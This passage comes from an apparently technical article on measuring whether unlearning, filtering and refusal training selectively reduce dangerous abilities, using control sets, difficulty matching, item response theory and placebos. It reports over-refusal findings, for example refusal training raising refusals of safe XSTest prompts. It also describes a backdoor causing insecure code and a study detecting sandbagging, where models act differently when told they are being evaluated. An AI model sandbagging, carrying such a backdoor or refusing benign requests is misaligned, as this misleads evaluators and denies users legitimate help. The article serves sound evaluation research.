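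LIRA's training included an explicit objective to preserve answers about general computing, so the near control measures knowledge that the method was designed to protect. Performance on harmless cybersecurity topics that the objective didn't cover could have fallen more.

Skills further from the target aren't always damaged less, so near controls can't replace far ones. In another experiment, Easley and Farquhar tried to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made Gemma 2 write insecure code. Circuit breaking left cross-entropy on harmless code unchanged but lowered the MMLU score by 6.8 points. A developer who tested only coding would have missed this drop.

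Using just one far control is also risky. O'Brien and colleagues' weaker filter lowered the score on hazardous biology by 9.0 points. The filtered model scored 7.0 points higher than the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and almost exactly the same on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. D would be −16 with LAMBADA as the control and −9 with HellaSwag. Neither test has much to do with biology, and the two models came from separate training runs, so the LAMBADA gain may have little to do with removing hazardous text. Averaging several far controls makes D less sensitive to an unrelated change in any one of them.

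### What near controls get wrong

Near controls have the opposite weakness, because an intervention may affect them directly. Evaluators often take near controls for WMDP from related MMLU subjects. Zhu and colleagues, for example, reported results on MMLU's computer security questions separately. They applied an unlearning method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) to Mistral-7B, using textbook-style text about cybersecurity that a language model had written. The WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 41.5% to 26.5%, and the MMLU computer security score fell from 66.0% to 27.0%.

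D is −15 − (−39) = +24 points, so by this calculation the method damaged harmless computer security knowledge more than hacking knowledge. This is partly a problem of scale, since the WMDP score had only 16.5 points to lose before it reached chance. But the example also shows how much spillover can distort a comparison with a near control. The model lost most of what it knew about computer security, and the formula treated that loss as general damage, even though MMLU as a whole fell by only 6.3 points.

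The amount of spillover depends on the method as well as the questions. With RMU and WMDP's own forget set, the same model's WMDP score fell by a similar amount, to 24.4%, but its computer security score fell by less than 2 points. The overlap check can flag a risk, but evaluators need the results to measure the effect, so they can't rule out a subject in advance as too close to use.

### Using a graded series

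An evaluator can use both near and far controls by testing a series of control sets, each less related to the sensitive subject than the last. The next table adds two control sets to the original one in the invented example, whose score fell by 6 points.

| Invented example | Change in score | D with this control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive questions | −20 points | |
| Near control: harmless questions on the same narrow topic | −12 points | −8 points |
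| Ordinary questions in the same field | −6 points | −14 points |
| Far control: unrelated questions | −1 point | −19 points |

Each value of D tests something different. The comparison with unrelated questions tests whether the model became worse at everything. It did not, since its score on those questions fell by only 1 point, compared with 20 on the dangerous-knowledge questions. But a model that had lost all its knowledge of biology could also produce a D of −19, so this value can't show that the intervention targeted dangerous knowledge.

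The comparison with ordinary questions shows that the loss went beyond a general decline in the field, since D is −14. The comparison with the near control shows how well the intervention distinguished dangerous material from closely related harmless material. Here D is only −8, and the near control itself fell 12 points. A developer should report that fall, because people doing legitimate work on the topic will have a noticeably worse model.

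The gaps between neighbouring rows divide up the 20 points. One point matches the loss on unrelated questions, another 5 match the extra loss across the field, another 6 match the extra loss on the narrow topic, and 8 appear only on the sensitive questions. The middle 11 points are ambiguous. If they are spillover from an intervention that affected a wider area than intended, the selective effect may be as large as 19 points. If they are general damage that affects specialised knowledge more than common knowledge, it may be as small as 8.

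The overlap check can help decide between these explanations. If most of the near control's loss is on questions that the forget set could help answer, spillover is the more likely cause. If the loss is just as large on questions unrelated to the forget set, general damage becomes more plausible.

Zhu and colleagues report a graded series of real scores for biosecurity but do not calculate D. The table gives changes in percentage points for Mistral-7B. "Expert text" is WMDP's forget set, and "generated text" is textbook-style writing by a language model.

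| Method and forget set | WMDP biology | College biology | College medicine | All of MMLU | GSM8K mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation Rerouting, expert text | −39.5 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| RMU, generated text | −36.6 | −6.9 | −4.2 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| RMU, expert text | −36.6 | −12.5 | −13.5 | −2.7 | −1.6 |
| ELM, expert text | −35.2 | −26.6 | −16.8 | −9.6 | −8.6 |

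All four models lost between 35 and 40 points on hazardous biology, so the sensitive test hardly distinguishes them. With mathematics as the control, D ranges from −38.0 for Representation Rerouting to −26.6 for ELM. With college biology as the control, it ranges from −36.3 to −8.6. ELM removed a lot of general biology knowledge, and college biology, the near control, shows this much more clearly than mathematics does.

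The two RMU rows are the most useful comparison because their WMDP scores are identical. With mathematics as the far control, D is slightly better for the model trained on expert text (−35.0 against −34.0). With college biology as the control, D is better for the model trained on generated text (−29.7 against −24.1), and college medicine gives the same ranking. A developer would probably want the model trained on generated text, since it kept more ordinary biology and medicine for the same reduction in hazardous knowledge, but the far control alone would have weakly supported choosing the other model.

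Rathi and Radford planned a graded series of controls for medicine, with biology as the closest subject and the others less related. Filtering individual tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) slightly lowered the biology score and left the more distant subjects unaffected, which is close to the ideal pattern.

The researchers also used the near control to compare methods. They trained models after removing between 3% and 50% of all training tokens, then plotted how well each model predicted biology papers against how well it predicted medical ones. Among models that predicted medical papers equally poorly, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with whole documents removed. Spillover does not invalidate a near control used in this way, because the researchers want to measure it.

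### Separating subject, form and wording

"Near" can refer to several kinds of similarity, which a single series from near to far can mix up. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SUITE that separates them. Its four topics concern historical events and public figures, so it does not measure dangerous knowledge, but the same design would work for that too. In one topic, the model is supposed to forget the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

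Sixteen tiers of questions move progressively further from the topic. The closest tier covers other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia and its disaster, then other accidents and space missions. Separate sets of questions test form and wording. The form controls copy the structure of the forget questions but ask about something else, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. The wording controls use a term from the topic in another sense, for example by asking the depth of Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor.

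Peleg and colleagues applied RMU to a small Llama model, using training data from an earlier benchmark. Accuracy on the closest tier, which covered other facts about the shuttle, fell from 44% to zero. Accuracy on the next five tiers rose slightly, from 36.0% to 37.6%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 86% to 84%. An evaluator whose nearest control was the Columbia disaster would have missed the damage to the closest tier.

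With gradient difference, accuracy on the questions that shared only their form with the forget questions fell from 36% to 6%. General knowledge also fell, from 86% to 64%, so some of this drop was broader damage, but the model seems to have partly learned to avoid a type of question. The wording controls revealed a different error. One question asked for the first letter to appear a second time in the word "Challenger", which requires no knowledge of history. The original model and the model unlearned with Peleg and colleagues' own method answered correctly. The models unlearned with the five other methods gave wrong or nonsensical answers.

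An evaluator could easily write similar sets for a dangerous subject. If the sensitive questions are about which mutation makes a virus more transmissible, a form control could be about which mutation gives a flower its colour, and a wording control could be about computer viruses. A large drop in the score on either control would suggest that the intervention was tied to a phrase or sentence pattern, and that part of the apparent safety effect might disappear if someone rephrased the question.

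### Controls that the model has practised

An unlearning method can look much better than it is if the evaluator tests the model on the same questions used in the retain set. Peleg and colleagues show this with the earlier benchmark, which measures retained knowledge on the questions used in training. After unlearning with negative preference optimization, the model's score on those questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5%. On new questions from the same five tiers, its score fell from 36.0% to 20.8%.

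The score on the practised control questions rose by 48.8 points, while the score on the new ones fell by 15.2. Because D subtracts the control's change, using the practised questions instead of the new ones would lower D by 64 points, whatever happened to the sensitive score. The method would appear to have improved the model's knowledge of related history while removing the target, when it had damaged that knowledge.

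Ko and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to repair an unlearned model by training it further on the harmless questions it had failed. Its average grade on the questions near the target rose from 3.5 to 7.5, slightly above the original model's 7.3. But a new search still found harmless prompts on which the repaired model averaged 1.5, so the old questions no longer measured how much harmless knowledge was missing. Some of the model's harmful answers had also returned.

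Training on near material can still help. When Peleg and colleagues replaced the earlier benchmark's training data with SUITE's broader retain set, most methods kept more knowledge on new questions. Gradient difference improved from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. But the test questions have to be new, and preferably some of the topics too. SUITE keeps its five most distant tiers out of training, so a model can't do well on them just by training on neighbouring questions.

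### Paired prompts for testing behaviour

When the sensitive task tests behaviour instead of knowledge, the best near control is often a harmless request on the same topic. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse to manipulate voters. The sensitive prompt might ask for a message that frightens elderly people out of voting by post, and the control might ask for one that explains to them how to vote by post. The audience, subject, format and length are the same, and only the purpose differs. If the model starts refusing both, it has learned to avoid the topic.

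Unrelated harmless prompts can't show whether a model's refusals are limited to harmful requests. A model that refuses every question about elections will still help with recipes, so a control set of recipes would make its refusals look well targeted.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for political persuasion. From each harmful prompt, a generator wrote a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart on the same topic, both of natural length. It varied the difference between the two from clear to borderline and discarded pairs that were malformed or off topic. For the final test, the researchers applied the same process to a separate, earlier collection of prompts, which gave them 1,539 harmful and 1,539 benign prompts.

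The first results showed that a control was needed. Training on refusals of harmful political prompts raised the refusal rate on such prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised the rate on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%. The difference-in-differences, or the gap between these two increases, is only about 3 points. But because XSTest covers many subjects, it could not show whether the model still answered ordinary political questions.

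Before the researchers added paired prompts to the training data, the model refused 91.9% of the harmful prompts and 32.9% of their benign partners. With pairs included, it refused 87.7% and 4.2%. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 4 percentage points and refusals of benign ones by 29, so the gap widened from 59 points to about 84. An evaluator who looked only at the harmful prompts would have recorded a small loss of safety and missed a large improvement in how well the model distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones.

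Some of that gain may come from the model learning the generator's habits in writing benign requests, since the training and test pairs came from different prompts but the same kind of generator. Pairs written by people or by a different generator would be a stronger test. Evaluators should also put both members of a pair in the same set, either training or test, because a model trained on one has seen most of the other.

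Matching existing prompts by risk score alone can pair tasks that differ in subject and skill. A risk score is the number a moderation system assigns to a message according to how likely it is to break content rules. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examines whether refusals drive users away from chatbots by comparing conversations in which a model refused with similar ones in which it did not. One version of the analysis matched prompts on the risk score alone and paired "Write a python code to destroy world" with a medical exam question about pressure on a facial nerve, because both scored about 0.012.

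The prompts in that pair differ in topic, request and format, so a difference in results between them could have many explanations. Across the 13 main comparisons, matching on risk score alone gave estimates that typically differed from Kireyev's preferred estimate by 4.4 percentage points. Matching on content similarity as well reduced the typical difference to 1.2 points.

However, stricter matching discards most of the data. For one model with 537 refused prompts, it produced only 61 pairs. Automatic matching can also pair two prompts that are almost identical in wording and equally harmful, whereas a paired control has to keep the topic while changing whether the request is acceptable. Kireyev wanted two users making essentially the same request, and the method found them, including two prompts that asked for something "bad" and something "harmful" in nearly the same words. Evaluators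 will usually get better pairs by writing them deliberately and having someone read both prompts.

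## Matching difficulty and choosing the scale of measurement

Even when control questions match the sensitive questions in subject, format and language, D can be misleading if one set is much harder for the model. This hardly matters in the running example, where the sets start at 70% and 72%. Published comparisons often start further apart. In Zhu and colleagues' test of computer security knowledge, the starting gap was nearly 25 points.

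### Scores with no room to move

A model that scores 30% on sensitive four-option questions can lose only 5 points before it reaches chance. Suppose its control score is 72%, and general damage removes half of its margin above chance on both sets. The sensitive score falls from 30% to 27.5% and the control score from 72% to 48.5%. Because the sensitive score had little room to fall, D is −2.5 − (−23.5) = +21 points, which could be misread as the intervention sparing the dangerous knowledge.

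A ceiling causes the opposite error when a model improves. Suppose better training raises the sensitive score from 60% to 70% and the control score from 97% to 98%. The control score could not have risen by more than 3 points, but a developer who overlooks this may take the resulting D of +9 to mean that dangerous ability grew faster than general ability. A ceiling can also hide damage, because a model for which the questions are very easy can lose a lot of ability and still answer nearly all of them correctly.

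Ceilings are common in tests of safe behaviour. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, a set of dialogues in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. A developer could hardly use that test to show that new safety training had helped.

An average in the middle of the range can hide the same problem. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared successive versions of two small open models on 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Average accuracy was between 37% and 48%, but Cacioli had to exclude 52% of the questions for the Llama models and 67% for the Qwen models because scores on those questions were stuck at 0% or 100%. Mild damage can only show up on the remaining questions. It can therefore affect scores very differently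 on two sets with the same average if one has more questions in the middle range, so evaluators should match the spread of difficulty as well as the average.

### Matching questions with other models

The safest way to measure difficulty is to use models that are not under test. An evaluator might run 20 reference models, all about as strong as the tested model and none derived from it, on every sensitive question and on a larger pool of candidate controls. The share of reference models that answer a question correctly is a simple measure of its difficulty. If 13 of the 20 get a sensitive question right, the evaluator pairs it with a control that 12 to 14 of them get right.

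Much weaker reference models would fail most of the hard questions, so their scores could not distinguish hard questions from very hard ones. Reference models that refuse sensitive questions would make those questions look harder than they are, so the evaluator should choose models that answer them.

The evaluator can then check that the original version of the tested model scores similarly on both sets. If it doesn't, it probably knows one subject unusually well for its overall ability. The evaluator should report that gap rather than swap questions to remove it.

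Predicting how hard a question is may eventually replace some of this work. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, warn that a model's average score on a subset of questions depends heavily on how hard those questions are. They built a system that predicts difficulty and used it to train a generator that writes questions at a requested difficulty. They tested the approach on 22 benchmarks and 172 models. A generator like this could supply controls for sensitive questions that have no natural match.

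### Why the tested model's own scores mislead

Matching the sets using the tested model's own answers, which the evaluator already has, can create an apparent change where none exists. Suppose a pool contains 800 harmless questions, and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. To match a score of 70% on the sensitive set, the evaluator keeps 280 questions that the model answered correctly and 120 that it got wrong. The control score is now 70%, but the model still has an even chance on every question, so it will score about 50% on the next run.

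The control score has fallen by 20 points without any intervention because of regression to the mean. If an intervention had selectively cut the sensitive score by 20 points, D would be about zero and the developer would miss the whole effect. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the error is usually smaller. Making the model give the same answer every time doesn't remove the error, because almost any retraining will change some answers to borderline questions.

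In Cacioli's results, Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but its accuracy on many individual questions changed much more. Among the questions Llama 3 had answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved by more than measurement error could explain, and none got worse. Among those it had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Part of this pattern is built in, since a question at 0% can only go up, and the analysis left out questions that stayed at the extremes. But with ten answers per question, luck in a single run can't explain most of the changes. The newer model got different questions right, so averaging many runs of the original model would reduce regression to the mean without removing it.

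Researchers who use difference-in-differences in other fields have studied the same error. Daw and Hatfield (2018) simulated health data in which a placebo programme had no effect. When the two groups differed only in their starting level, the ordinary calculation found no effect, but matching individuals on that level produced a false one. The error was larger when the groups started further apart and when earlier outcomes predicted later ones less well.

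Matching on earlier outcomes can still be worthwhile. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, re-examined a study of how losing a principal affects mathematics scores in Missouri schools. Schools that lost a principal were often already in decline, so the average school was a poor comparison. Matching on past scores helps to the extent that those scores reliably reflect hidden differences between schools, but it also forces the starting gap between the groups to zero, which defeats the purpose of subtracting that gap. In this study, matching probably did more good than harm. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* also reports that such matching reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

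AI evaluators can usually avoid this trade-off by using reference models' scores to match difficulty. Luck affects those scores too, so a control that 13 of 20 reference models got right may be harder than it looks. But it is equally hard for the tested model before and after the intervention, so the error makes the difficulty match worse without creating a false change in the tested model's score.

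### When the scale reverses the result

Suppose the control score falls from 95% to 90% and the sensitive score falls from 60% to 52%. The sensitive score falls by 3 percentage points more, but the control score falls more when both are measured in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

| Invented case | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log odds |
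| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive questions | 60% | 52% | −8 | −0.33 |
| Control questions | 95% | 90% | −5 | −0.75 |
| D | | | −3 | +0.42 |

In log odds, the control score fell from ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. A change of a given number of percentage points is larger on this scale near 0% or 100% than in the middle. The model's error rate doubled on the control questions, from 5% to 10%, but rose by only a fifth on the sensitive questions, from 40% to 48%.

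The sensitive score expected from general damage alone depends on the scale. In percentage points, the expected score is 55%, so the actual 52% suggests a small selective effect. In log odds, the expected score is about 42%, so 52% suggests that the intervention damaged the dangerous ability less than it damaged general capabilities.

Neither scale is always right, and the four scores can't show which one fits the parallel-change assumption. Predictions made in log odds never fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Points are easier to interpret because they directly show how many more of the dangerous questions a model can answer. A developer should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report both. If the two results have different signs, as they do here, the data don't support a claim of selective reduction.

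In the running example they agree:

| Running example (invented) | Before | After | Change in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive questions | 70% | 50% | −0.85 |
| Control questions | 72% | 66% | −0.28 |
| D | | | −0.57 |

Without a selective effect, the expected sensitive score after the intervention is 63.8% on the log odds scale and 64% in points. The estimated selective effect is therefore 13.8 points on the log odds scale instead of 14. The two estimates are close because the two sets started with similar scores. If both sets start at exactly the same score, the one that ends lower has fallen further on every scale, so the choice of scale can change the size of D but not its sign.

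### When parallel changes survive a change of scale

Economists meet this problem with wages, where two groups may change in parallel in dollars but not in logarithms. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved that the assumption holds on every scale that preserves the order of outcomes in essentially three situations:

- Treatment is as good as random, so without it both groups would have the same distribution of outcomes at each point in time.
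- Without treatment, the distribution of outcomes would not have changed in either group.
- The same fraction of each group behaves as if randomly assigned, and outcomes for everyone else would have stayed the same.

They illustrate the mixed case with simulated earnings. Half of the workers are young, and their earnings change over time in the same way in both groups. The other half are older, and their earnings differ between the groups but stay constant over time. Average earnings rise by 10.47 in both groups (from 22.65 to 33.12 in one and from 51.10 to 61.57 in the other), and average log earnings rise by 0.50 in both.

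For AI evaluations, the random case would mean drawing sensitive and control questions at random from one pool. This is impossible because a question's content determines whether it is sensitive, but careful matching on difficulty approximates it. The unchanged case corresponds to an intervention with no general capability shift. In the mixed case, damage would have to change the model's results on the same share of questions in both sets, and in the same way, while its results on all other questions stayed fixed.

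These conditions are strict, and according to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, they probably fail in most places where researchers use it. Roth and Sant'Anna show that data can sometimes rule them out. When they applied the conditions to American minimum wage rises between 2007 and 2015, the calculation implied a negative number of jobs paying about $5 to $7 an hour. When they started from 2010 instead, they found no clear violation.

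The choice of scale can matter even when answers are scored right or wrong. Changing the scale of a single answer only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which Roth and Sant'Anna confirm is harmless. But evaluators who use log odds transform the average score of a whole set, which the result for single answers does not cover. A parallel change in averages is guaranteed to stay parallel on every scale only if the sets start with the same average score or there is no general shift.

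### Correcting for guessing

On multiple-choice questions, part of the score comes from luck. If a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, the share it knows is

known share = (score − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k).

If the questions in the running example have four options, the sensitive score corrected for guessing falls from 60% to 33.3%, and the corrected control score falls from 62.7% to 54.7%. The correction changes D from −14 to −18.7 points. When both sets have the same number of options, the correction multiplies every change by the same factor, here 4/3, so it can't reverse the sign of D in points. The correction matters more when one set has four options and the other has ten or asks for written answers. It also affects log odds, where D goes from −0.57 to −0.77.

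Models don't always guess evenly. For example, the longest-answer strategy that O'Brien and colleagues tested on WMDP beats chance without any knowledge of biology, and the formula would count the margin above chance as knowledge. Some unlearned models score slightly below chance, which gives a negative estimate of the share of questions they know and leaves the log odds undefined. An evaluator who expects scores this low should plan to report percentage points as well.

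### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing and makes the comparison question by question. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, β. In the simplest version,

log odds of a correct answer = θ − β,

so a model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. If general damage lowers a model's ability by 0.5, its log odds fall by 0.5 on every question, easy or hard. This is the parallel-change assumption in log odds, applied to single questions. The log odds of a set's average score follow it only approximately when the questions vary in difficulty.

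Most recent studies add a discrimination parameter, α, which describes how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker models:

log odds of a correct answer = α(θ − β).

If a model's ability falls from 1 to 0.5, its chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 falls from 73% to 62% when α = 1, and from 88% to 73% when α = 2. Two sets of questions can therefore match on difficulty but lose different amounts of accuracy when a model is damaged. This may be a particular problem for WMDP, whose biology part had the most uneven discrimination of the six safety tests that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed. A few of its questions provided most of the information about which models were stronger.

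A third version adds a guessing parameter for each question, which in effect corrects for guessing without assuming that guesses are spread evenly across the answer options. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three versions in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*

To use these models for D, an evaluator can estimate the question parameters from reference models, then estimate the tested model's ability separately on the sensitive and control sets, before and after the intervention. D is the change in sensitive ability minus the change in control ability. This method allows for sets of unequal difficulty and spreads out scores near the ceiling. In Spagliardi and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic Red Team, two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units of ability. However, the test has 1,000 prompts, so the higher score corresponds to about one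 unsafe answer, and one or two more would probably have changed the ability estimate substantially.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77% of the variation in the models' abilities, compared with 47% for a single factor. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, which suggests that a truthfulness test would be a poor control for a refusal test. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful, so a higher refusal score may only mean that a model refuses more requests of all kinds.

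The same study tested whether answer patterns can reveal sandbagging, in which a model changes its behavior in response to signs that it is being evaluated. The researchers told models in a prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They then calculated person-fit, which measures how plausible a model's pattern of answers is for its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has poor fit.

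With a cutoff that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, person-fit detected at least 80% of runs in which the model became cautious only on certain prompts. It detected 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a higher safety score. Comparing the model's ability, estimated from 40 questions, with an earlier estimate detected 84% of these runs, and the two checks together detected 94% to 97% of all kinds. The sandbagging in these tests was naive, produced by a prompt, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be much harder to catch.

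Person-fit statistics might also help to recognise a selective effect. General damage should make a model's answers look like those of a weaker model, while an intervention that removes knowledge of one subject should cause failures that the model's overall ability doesn't predict.

### Comparing question by question

Differential item functioning means that a question is easier or harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. It was first used to look for unfair exam questions. The groups can also be models with and without an intervention, with the control score as the measure of overall ability. A sensitive question then shows differential functioning if the intervention lowers results on it by more than the general shift predicts. Testing for this is in effect a difference-in-differences analysis of one question.

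The ability measure should come from the controls alone. If it includes the sensitive questions, a strong selective effect lowers the ability estimate, and the unaffected controls then seem to have become easier.

The Mantel-Haenszel method is a common way to do the calculation. Suppose a developer has 60 models with an intervention and 60 without it, and wants to examine one sensitive question. The developer sorts all 120 models into bands by control score, then counts right and wrong answers within each band.

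| Control score (invented case) | With intervention: right / wrong | Without intervention: right / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 6 / 24 | 5 / 5 |
| Middle | 10 / 10 | 15 / 5 |
| High | 8 / 2 | 27 / 3 |
| All models | 24 / 36 | 47 / 13 |

If we ignore the bands, the odds of a correct answer are 24/36 with the intervention and 47/13 without it, a ratio of 0.18. But half of the models with the intervention are in the low band, compared with a sixth of those without it, so part of this gap comes from weaker general ability.

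To compare results within the same band, the developer calculates two products from each band's counts and divides each by the number of models in the band, which is 40 in every band here. The first product is right answers with the intervention times wrong answers without it, which adds up across the bands to (6×5 + 10×5 + 8×3)/40 = 2.6. The second is wrong answers with the intervention times right answers without it, which adds up to (24×5 + 10×15 + 2×27)/40 = 8.1. The combined odds ratio is 2.6/8.1 = 0.32.

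A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between models of equal ability. Here the intervention cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third, a smaller effect than the raw ratio of 0.18 but still a large one. Models within a wide band can still differ in ability, and a narrow band may contain too few models to compare.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* to audit HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability did equally well on each of 398 items. At the usual 5% threshold, about 20 items would look unequal by chance, so the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of results with no real difference and based their cutoff on the largest value in each set.

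HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. Thirteen items crossed the cutoff when the researchers matched models on overall score, but only one still did when they matched models on ability within each type of request. A model's response to a copyright request depends partly on whether it memorised the text, so its overall score is a poor predictor of how it should do on such items.

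Closer matching can also hide a real difference. Stewart and colleagues estimated ability for each type from the same items they were testing, so the estimates may have absorbed real differences between the developers. The researchers therefore don't rule out such differences. Near controls can also hide a real difference, because of spillover.

The audit also includes a clear example of a general gap without a selective one. Closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and open-weight models averaged 0.507, but no item separated the two groups among models of equal ability.

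### Questions that change in translation

Language can affect individual questions in ways an overall score doesn't show. Dhar and colleagues tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on translated versions of two benchmarks. They identified anchors, questions whose difficulty ranking varied little between languages, and used them to put the languages on a common scale. Then they looked for other questions that were noticeably harder or easier in translation than in English.

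On average, 48.3% of the questions tested from a set of school mathematics problems functioned differently in other languages than in English, as did 31.8% in a multilingual version of MMLU. The shares were highest in Swahili, at 63% and 69%. Questions matched for difficulty in English may not stay matched in translation, so a developer who translates both task sets should repeat the matching in each language.

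Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied refusals of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Their formula includes the model's ability, the prompt's difficulty in English, the language's overall difficulty, and any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. After allowing for the overall effect of the language, they found that 44% of the prompts they compared were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and between 17% and 27% for the other seven languages.

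Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty, but bad translations caused some of the most extreme cases. One translation turned a prompt about hot-wiring a car into a prompt about warming it, so a safe answer gives little evidence about the model's safety training.

### How few models these estimates rest on

Exam boards often have results from thousands of people. Studies of AI models have far fewer test-takers, and many of those are close relatives.

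| Study | Test-takers | Questions or prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 models, of which 134 entered the factor analysis | 5,067 after exclusions |
| Dhar and colleagues | 102 and 103 models on the two benchmarks | 250 and 400 per language |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 models, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic | 398 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 base models | 315 in each of ten languages |
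| Spagliardi and colleagues, WMDP biology | 29 models | 1,273 |

Stewart and colleagues grouped 11 Anthropic models into three ability bands, an average of fewer than four models per band. Spagliardi and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of each WMDP biology question from at most 29 answers. They warn that such parameters describe a question only in relation to the models that answered it.

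Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from so few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 HarmBench questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this figure to 76%. Dhar and colleagues found that difficulty rankings were much more consistent across languages than discrimination rankings. An evaluator with a few dozen reference models can probably rely more on the difficulty estimates than on the discrimination estimates, even though questions do differ in discrimination.

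A developer who tests one model before and after an intervention has only one test-taker in each group, which is too few for Mantel-Haenszel. Running the model a hundred times would measure how stable its answers are, but not how other models would respond to the same intervention. The developer can still use the reference models' results to match the two sets on difficulty, then calculate D in both points and log odds.

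## Adding placebo interventions and ablations

Even with well-matched controls, a negative D does not show which part of an intervention caused the selective effect. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 dangerous requests paired with refusals, and the model then does worse on the sensitive tasks than the controls predict. The refusals may be responsible, but the model also received extra training, many short answers and many prompts on one subject, and any of these could hurt the sensitive tasks more than the controls. Moonshot's comparison of its model with and without the cuts to hacking material has a similar ambiguity, since removing that much technical text of any kind might have had some effect.

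A placebo intervention matches the real procedure except for the ingredient that the developer thinks produces safety. An ablation is a version of the model or method with one component left out. Both produce a second modified model, which the developer runs on the same sensitive and control tasks as the first.

| Intervention | Placebo | What the placebo lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training | Fine-tuning on as many harmless examples, for as many steps | Refusals of harmful requests |
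| Unlearning | The same algorithm aimed at a harmless subject | Hazardous text |
| Data filtering | Removing a random share of the training data, equal to the filtered share | The choice of dangerous documents |
| Steering | A random direction of equal strength | The direction linked to the behaviour |

The placebo should also match the real procedure in smaller details, such as the learning rate, the length of the examples and the layers that the developer steers. For unlearning, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text is a poor match, because methods like RMU scramble activations on purpose. Running RMU on medieval history would be closer, as long as none of the control questions are about medieval history. For data filtering, the developer should count the removed data in tokens rather than documents, since dangerous documents may be longer than average. The filtering placebo needs its own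 full training run, so a developer may only be able to run it on a smaller model.

### Two ways to use the placebo's result

Suppose the developer in the invented example gives a placebo to another copy of the original model, and the copy's score falls by 3 points on the sensitive questions and 2 on the controls.

| Invented example | Real intervention | Placebo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
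| Sensitive questions | −20 points | −3 points | −17 points |
| Control questions | −6 points | −2 points | −4 points |
| D | −14 points | −1 point | −13 points |

The simplest correction subtracts the placebo's D from the real one, which gives −14 − (−1) = −13 points.

The other correction uses the placebo to calibrate the controls. The placebo lowered the model's score by 3 points on the sensitive questions for every 2 on the controls, so the sensitive questions seem to be 1.5 times as responsive to general damage. The earlier calculation for uneven damage used the same ratio, which puts the general fall on the sensitive questions at 9 points instead of 6 and the selective effect at −11 points.

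The answers differ because the real intervention lowered the control score by 4 points more than the placebo did, and the two methods make different assumptions about how much this extra damage lowered the sensitive score. Subtraction assumes 4 points, for a total general fall of 3 + 4 = 7. Calibration assumes 6 points, for a total of 3 + 6 = 9. In the earlier algebra, with a = 1.5 and b = 1, the bias in D is −1 for the placebo and −3 for the real intervention, so subtraction removes only a third of the real intervention's bias.

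Subtraction is right if the imbalance comes from something both procedures share and doesn't grow with the damage. For example, both might teach the model a new answer format that lowers its score on the sensitive questions by one extra point. Calibration is right if general damage always affects the sensitive questions 1.5 times as much as the controls and the real intervention caused more of it. If the extra 4 points on the controls are spillover, both methods subtract too much, because only the placebo's 3 points are general damage. The selective effect is then −17.

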